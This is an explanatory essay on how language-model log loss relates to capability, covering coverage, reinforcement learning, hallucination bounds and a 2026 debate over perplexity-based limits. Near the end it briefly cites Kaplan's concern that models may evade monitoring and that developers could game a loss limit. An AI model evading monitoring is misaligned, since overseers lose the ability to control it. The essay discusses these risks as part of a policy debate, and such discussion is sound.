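| Probabilities | Loss | One sample right | Greedy choice | Very large vote | At least one right in ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
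| Right 0.4, six wrong at 0.1 each | 1.32 bits | 40% | Right | Right | 99.4% |
| Right 0.4, one wrong at 0.5, others 0.1 in total | 1.32 bits | 40% | Wrong | Wrong | 99.4% |
| Right 0.3, seven wrong at 0.1 each | 1.74 bits | 30% | Right | Right | 97.2% |

The model in the last row has a higher loss than the one above it, but its greedy choice is right.

How often a model's most probable answer is right depends on what its probabilities represent. If a calibrated model gives one answer a probability of 0.4 and six others 0.1 each, the top answer is right on only 40% of such problems. Greedy choice then succeeds 40% of the time and sampling 22%. But Nakkiran and colleagues found that when base models reasoned before answering grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, even when it had only a weak plurality. In that situation, a vote across samples solves many more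 problems than a single sample does.

Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, can also miss the most likely answer. If the right answer begins with A and all six wrong ones begin with B, then B has a probability of 0.6 as the first token. The model writes B, which rules out the right answer even though it was the most likely of the seven. The parity models failed under greedy decoding for much the same reason.

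### Coverage

The last column of the table gives pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten samples is right. Pass@k, the same measure for k samples, suits tasks where a proof checker, a program's tests or something similar can pick out the right sample. It is one way to measure coverage, the probability a model gives to good answers, and hence how many samples it needs to produce one.

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) studies how next-token training builds coverage. Let $q$ be the distribution that the training texts come from and $p$ the model's distribution. For a chosen number $N$, the coverage profile is

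$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y \sim q}\!\left[\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} \ge N\right],$$

the share of responses to which the model gives no more than $1/N$ of their true probability. A low value is good. It means that for most responses, $N$ samples from the model are about as likely to include the response as one sample from the source.

This makes sense of the earlier example, in which log loss favours a model that hedges evenly across eight lemmas over one that is right 99% of the time but otherwise gives the correct lemma almost no probability. The hedger does worse with one try, but with a proof checker and at least 35 tries it succeeds more often, because it fails only if it misses the right lemma every time. The other model stays at 99% however often it tries.

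A short calculation connects coverage to loss. Suppose a model's expected loss on a response is $D$ bits above the lowest possible. Every response that the model underrates by a factor of $N$ or more adds at least $\log_2 N$ bits to the excess, and the responses it overrates can offset this by at most 1 bit on average. So

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{D+1}{\log_2 N}.$$

If $D$ is 4 bits, the model underrates at most half of the responses by a factor of 1,024 or more. But $D$ adds up over a text, so an excess of 0.01 bits per token comes to 20 bits over 2,000 tokens. The bound is then useless unless $N$ is more than two million.

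The main theorem of *The Coverage Principle* shows that when a model has the lowest log loss on its training data, its coverage of new data can improve faster than its log loss. Longer texts alone weaken the guarantee for log loss but not the one for coverage, which becomes stronger as $N$ increases. A model could therefore have useful coverage while its total loss on long texts is still well above the minimum.

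The theorem assumes that training finds the best available model, but the parity and path-star experiments showed that gradient descent can fail to do so. The model's coverage also depends on the corpus. If the training texts contain hardly any solutions of some kind, a model that imitates them well will rarely produce such solutions.

### Does reinforcement learning add new solutions?

Reinforcement learning with a correctness reward usually makes a single sample more likely to be right. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches the model new solutions or mostly raises the probability of solutions that the base model already produced occasionally.

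Audrey Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this concentration "sharpening". In their theory, the model gets no outside reward. It scores its own answers, for example by the probability it gives them, and trains towards the highest-scoring ones. The number of samples this takes depends on coverage. For example, a model that gives its best answer a probability of 1 in 1,000 has to draw about 1,000 samples to find it.

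The simplest way to sharpen a distribution is to raise every probability to some power and rescale. Using the fourth power raises the right answer in the table's first row from 40% to 98%. In the second row, where a wrong answer is the most likely, it lowers the right answer from 40% to 29%. A correctness reward doesn't have this problem, because the grader rejects a wrong answer however confident the model is in it.

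In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) sharpened a base model's distribution without any training. They sampled whole solutions from the distribution raised to a power, which requires generating many more tokens than ordinary sampling. On 500 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from about 50% to about 75%, compared with about 79% after reinforcement learning. For this model and these problems, the base model could achieve most of the gain from reinforcement learning without training.

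Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of samples grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead of its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 samples. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, one base model solved every problem that its trained version did, plus four more.

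Curves like these cross when training makes a model reliable on some problems and unable to solve others. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem, and training raises this to 90% on 60% of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. The expected share of problems solved with one sample rises from 5% to 54%. With 256 samples per problem, it falls from nearly 100% to 60%.

One objection is that a model can guess the right answer by luck if it is sampled many times. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picks one at random has a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 tries. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted a sample as correct only if its answer was right and another language model judged its reasoning to be correct.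 A trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME problems by this measure, even with very many samples. The result depends on the judge's accuracy, but it weakens the argument from crossing curves on tests with short answers.

Other replies looked at tasks that the starting model could barely do. *ProRL* (2025), from researchers at NVIDIA, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the starting model failed on every attempt. On some mathematics tests, though, its pass@k at large $k$ stayed level or fell, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The starting model had already learned from a stronger reasoning model's solutions, so its abilities didn't come purely from text prediction.

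*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) is a cleaner test. It taught a model invented string functions one at a time, then rewarded it for correctly applying one function to the output of another. The model could then handle longer chains of functions than it had trained on, which training only on its own correct answers did not achieve. A new combination of old skills is arguably a new solution, even if the base model gave each step a reasonable probability. Ran-Milo and colleagues' 2026 proof is consistent with this, since their model needed enough simple training problems to learn graph search from rewards.

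Part of the dispute is about when a model counts as able to solve a problem. A model that hedges at all ten forks of the earlier proof finds the right path once in 59,049 tries, so 256 samples would include it only 0.4% of the time. A test with 256 samples would usually count the problem as one the model can't solve, although the solution has a nonzero probability and a long enough training run could find it. The evidence for concentration is strong for fairly short training on mathematics, where base models already have good coverage, but much weaker for long training on tasks that build up from easy cases to hard ones.

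A base model's log loss is a better guide to what reinforcement learning can build on than to how good the model's first answer will be. Log loss can rise even as answers improve, as it did when Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained small models with a correctness reward.

### Starting from a more peaked distribution

It might seem that a base model should hedge widely to give reinforcement learning plenty to explore. Wu and colleagues tested this by changing the pretraining loss. They replaced the true token's usual reward of $1/p$ with

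$$\left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{(1-p)^{\beta}}.$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ gives ordinary log loss. With $\beta = -0.25$, a true token at a probability of one half gets a reward of 2.28 instead of 2, which pushes the model towards more peaked predictions. With $\beta = 0.5$ the reward is 1.63, and the predictions stay flatter. (Both changes give up log loss's guarantee that honest probabilities score best.)

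In one study, researchers pretrained models on 500 billion tokens, then on another 100 billion with more reasoning text, and then used reinforcement learning on mathematics. Final perplexity was similar under all the settings. But after reinforcement learning, the 4-billion and 10-billion-parameter models with peaked pretraining did better than those with flat pretraining on average accuracy over 128 samples, majority vote and pass@64. The flat models began with more variety but lost it early in reinforcement learning, and their answers became much shorter.

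The peaked base models also had higher pass@64 in mathematics and programming before any reinforcement learning, so concentrating probability had not reduced their coverage. A likely reason is that flat predictions give some probability to wrong tokens. If each token of a 200-token solution has a 1% chance of being a fatal error, the model completes the solution 13% of the time. Halving the error rate raises this to 37%, but lowers the loss by only about 0.007 bits per token. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues also got good results from a setting that penalised only tokens outside the model's top 100, and so did not penalise the plausible alternatives.

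The benefit seems to appear only in models above a certain size. For models with 1 billion parameters, average scores after pretraining hardly differed, at 31.4 with the peaked setting, 31.6 with ordinary log loss and 31.1 with the flat setting. Still, the larger models show that two models with nearly equal perplexity can later get different results.

### False statements from honest probabilities

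When a model hedges across many answers but has to write down just one, that answer is usually false. Suppose a base model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. It can't do better on log loss, but if the text so far is "She was born on", a sampled date is wrong 364 times in 365. The model could decline to give a date, but log loss trains it to do so only as often as authors do at such points.

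Kalai and colleagues turn this into a general bound. They compare writing true statements with the apparently easier task of telling true statements from false ones. Let $V$ be the set of true statements, $E$ the set of plausible false ones, and $\delta$ the model's calibration gap. One can use the model as a classifier by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$. If this classifier has an error rate of $c$ on a test where half the statements are true, the share of false statements in the model's own output is at least

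$$2c - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

To see why, let $f$ be the share of false statements that the classifier accepts and $g$ the share of true ones that it rejects, so that $2c = f + g$. Each accepted false statement has a probability above $1/|E|$, so together they make up at least $f$ of the model's output. Because the model is nearly calibrated, the rejected statements make up at least $g - \delta$ of the output. Each of these has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so the true ones make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of the output and the false ones at least $g - \delta - |V|/|E|$. Adding the two amounts of false output gives the bound.

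A well-calibrated model that misjudges 10% of statements will write at least about 20% false ones if false alternatives greatly outnumber true statements. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues tie the error rate to how often each fact appears in training. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Despite the bound, a model can avoid stating false birthdays by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then be badly calibrated as a predictor of text and have a very high loss. So good log loss and truthful output can conflict wherever the model lacks knowledge. Lowering the loss reduces false statements if the model learns facts or works out answers, but not if it only hedges better over dates.

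### Drift in long texts

If a model matched human text perfectly, its average entropy per token while writing would equal its log loss on human text, because the expected loss of a correct forecast is its entropy. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, examined how far real models depart from this equality. Over a long output, a model's entropy per token tends to climb above its loss on human text, and the quality of the text declines. Log loss doesn't measure this drift because it is computed with teacher forcing, where the model predicts each token from the preceding human text instead of its own output.

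Across models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, the larger ones had a lower loss but accumulated error at about the same rate as the smaller ones. A simplified mathematical model gives a possible explanation. In that model, when a large part of the data consists of rare items, as in language, this drift shrinks only very slowly as training data grows.

Developers usually deal with drift by truncation, which removes the least likely tokens before sampling. Truncation makes the text better but less varied, and it raises the model's log loss because writers sometimes use unlikely words. Cao and colleagues prove that a model could in principle reduce its entropy without increasing its loss if it could predict how uncertain the rest of a text would be after each possible token. In a long proof, such a predictor might steer the model away from steps that would leave it uncertain how to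 continue a page later. The result assumes that someone can train the predictor, which may be hard.

### Perplexity as a yardstick for limits

The relation between loss and ability became a policy question in late 2026. In the essay that published OpenAI's losses, Pachocki argues that most methods of improving AI draw on intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. He proposes that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that developers would promise not to cross a limit until they understood their models' behaviour better and had better tools for monitoring it. Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be.

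Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each increase, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

In OpenAI's figures, ability rises as loss falls. The journalist 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and 0.91 for GPT-4, which could make good use of a chain of thought. Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics came below 0.8, and at about 0.76 models solved a series of long-standing open problems. But people matched these abilities to the numbers afterwards. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level.

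Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main one is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures he used, which set OpenAI's losses beside Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks:

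| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit between 0.876 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

These losses describe the base models, before reinforcement learning, and o1 and o3 were probably built on the same base as GPT-4o or a very similar one. Their equal losses therefore show how much more a developer can get out of a base model of a given quality, not that reinforcement learning left text prediction unchanged. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had the training in long reasoning that o1 and o3 had, and of those two, the model with the lower loss scored higher. In Kaplan's reading, loss tends to set a lower bound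 on what a model can do, but no upper bound.

According to 杨, Pachocki had conceded part of this, acknowledging that a chain of thought can greatly improve performance without lowering perplexity and that nobody knows the irreducible entropy of the test data. When the loss is close to that entropy, a tiny drop could bring a large gain in ability. The ten forks give one reason to take this seriously, since solving all of them would lower the loss by only 0.008 bits per token.

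Kaplan's other two drawbacks concern incentives. He argues that a developer could easily make its measured loss worse, for example by changing how it trains, without making the model less capable (凤凰网, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应*, 2026). The opening example shows how easy this might be. If the model lowers the right answer's probability from 0.4 to 0.2 and divides the difference among the six wrong ones, its loss rises by one bit, but its greedy choice is still right. A limit on pretraining alone could also encourage developers to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. He would track loss together with capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

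Each company also measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Mowshowitz still considers the figures highly useful, but notes that they barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the recent steep fall is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but adds that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

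If the steep fall is real, it is puzzling that broad measures of capability show no matching break in their trends. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a tentative explanation that researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, offered on December 5. They suggested that models differ in how well they use many output tokens, which perplexity doesn't measure. If so, two models could be equally good at predicting the next line of a proof, while only one could use several pages of its own working to find the lemma.
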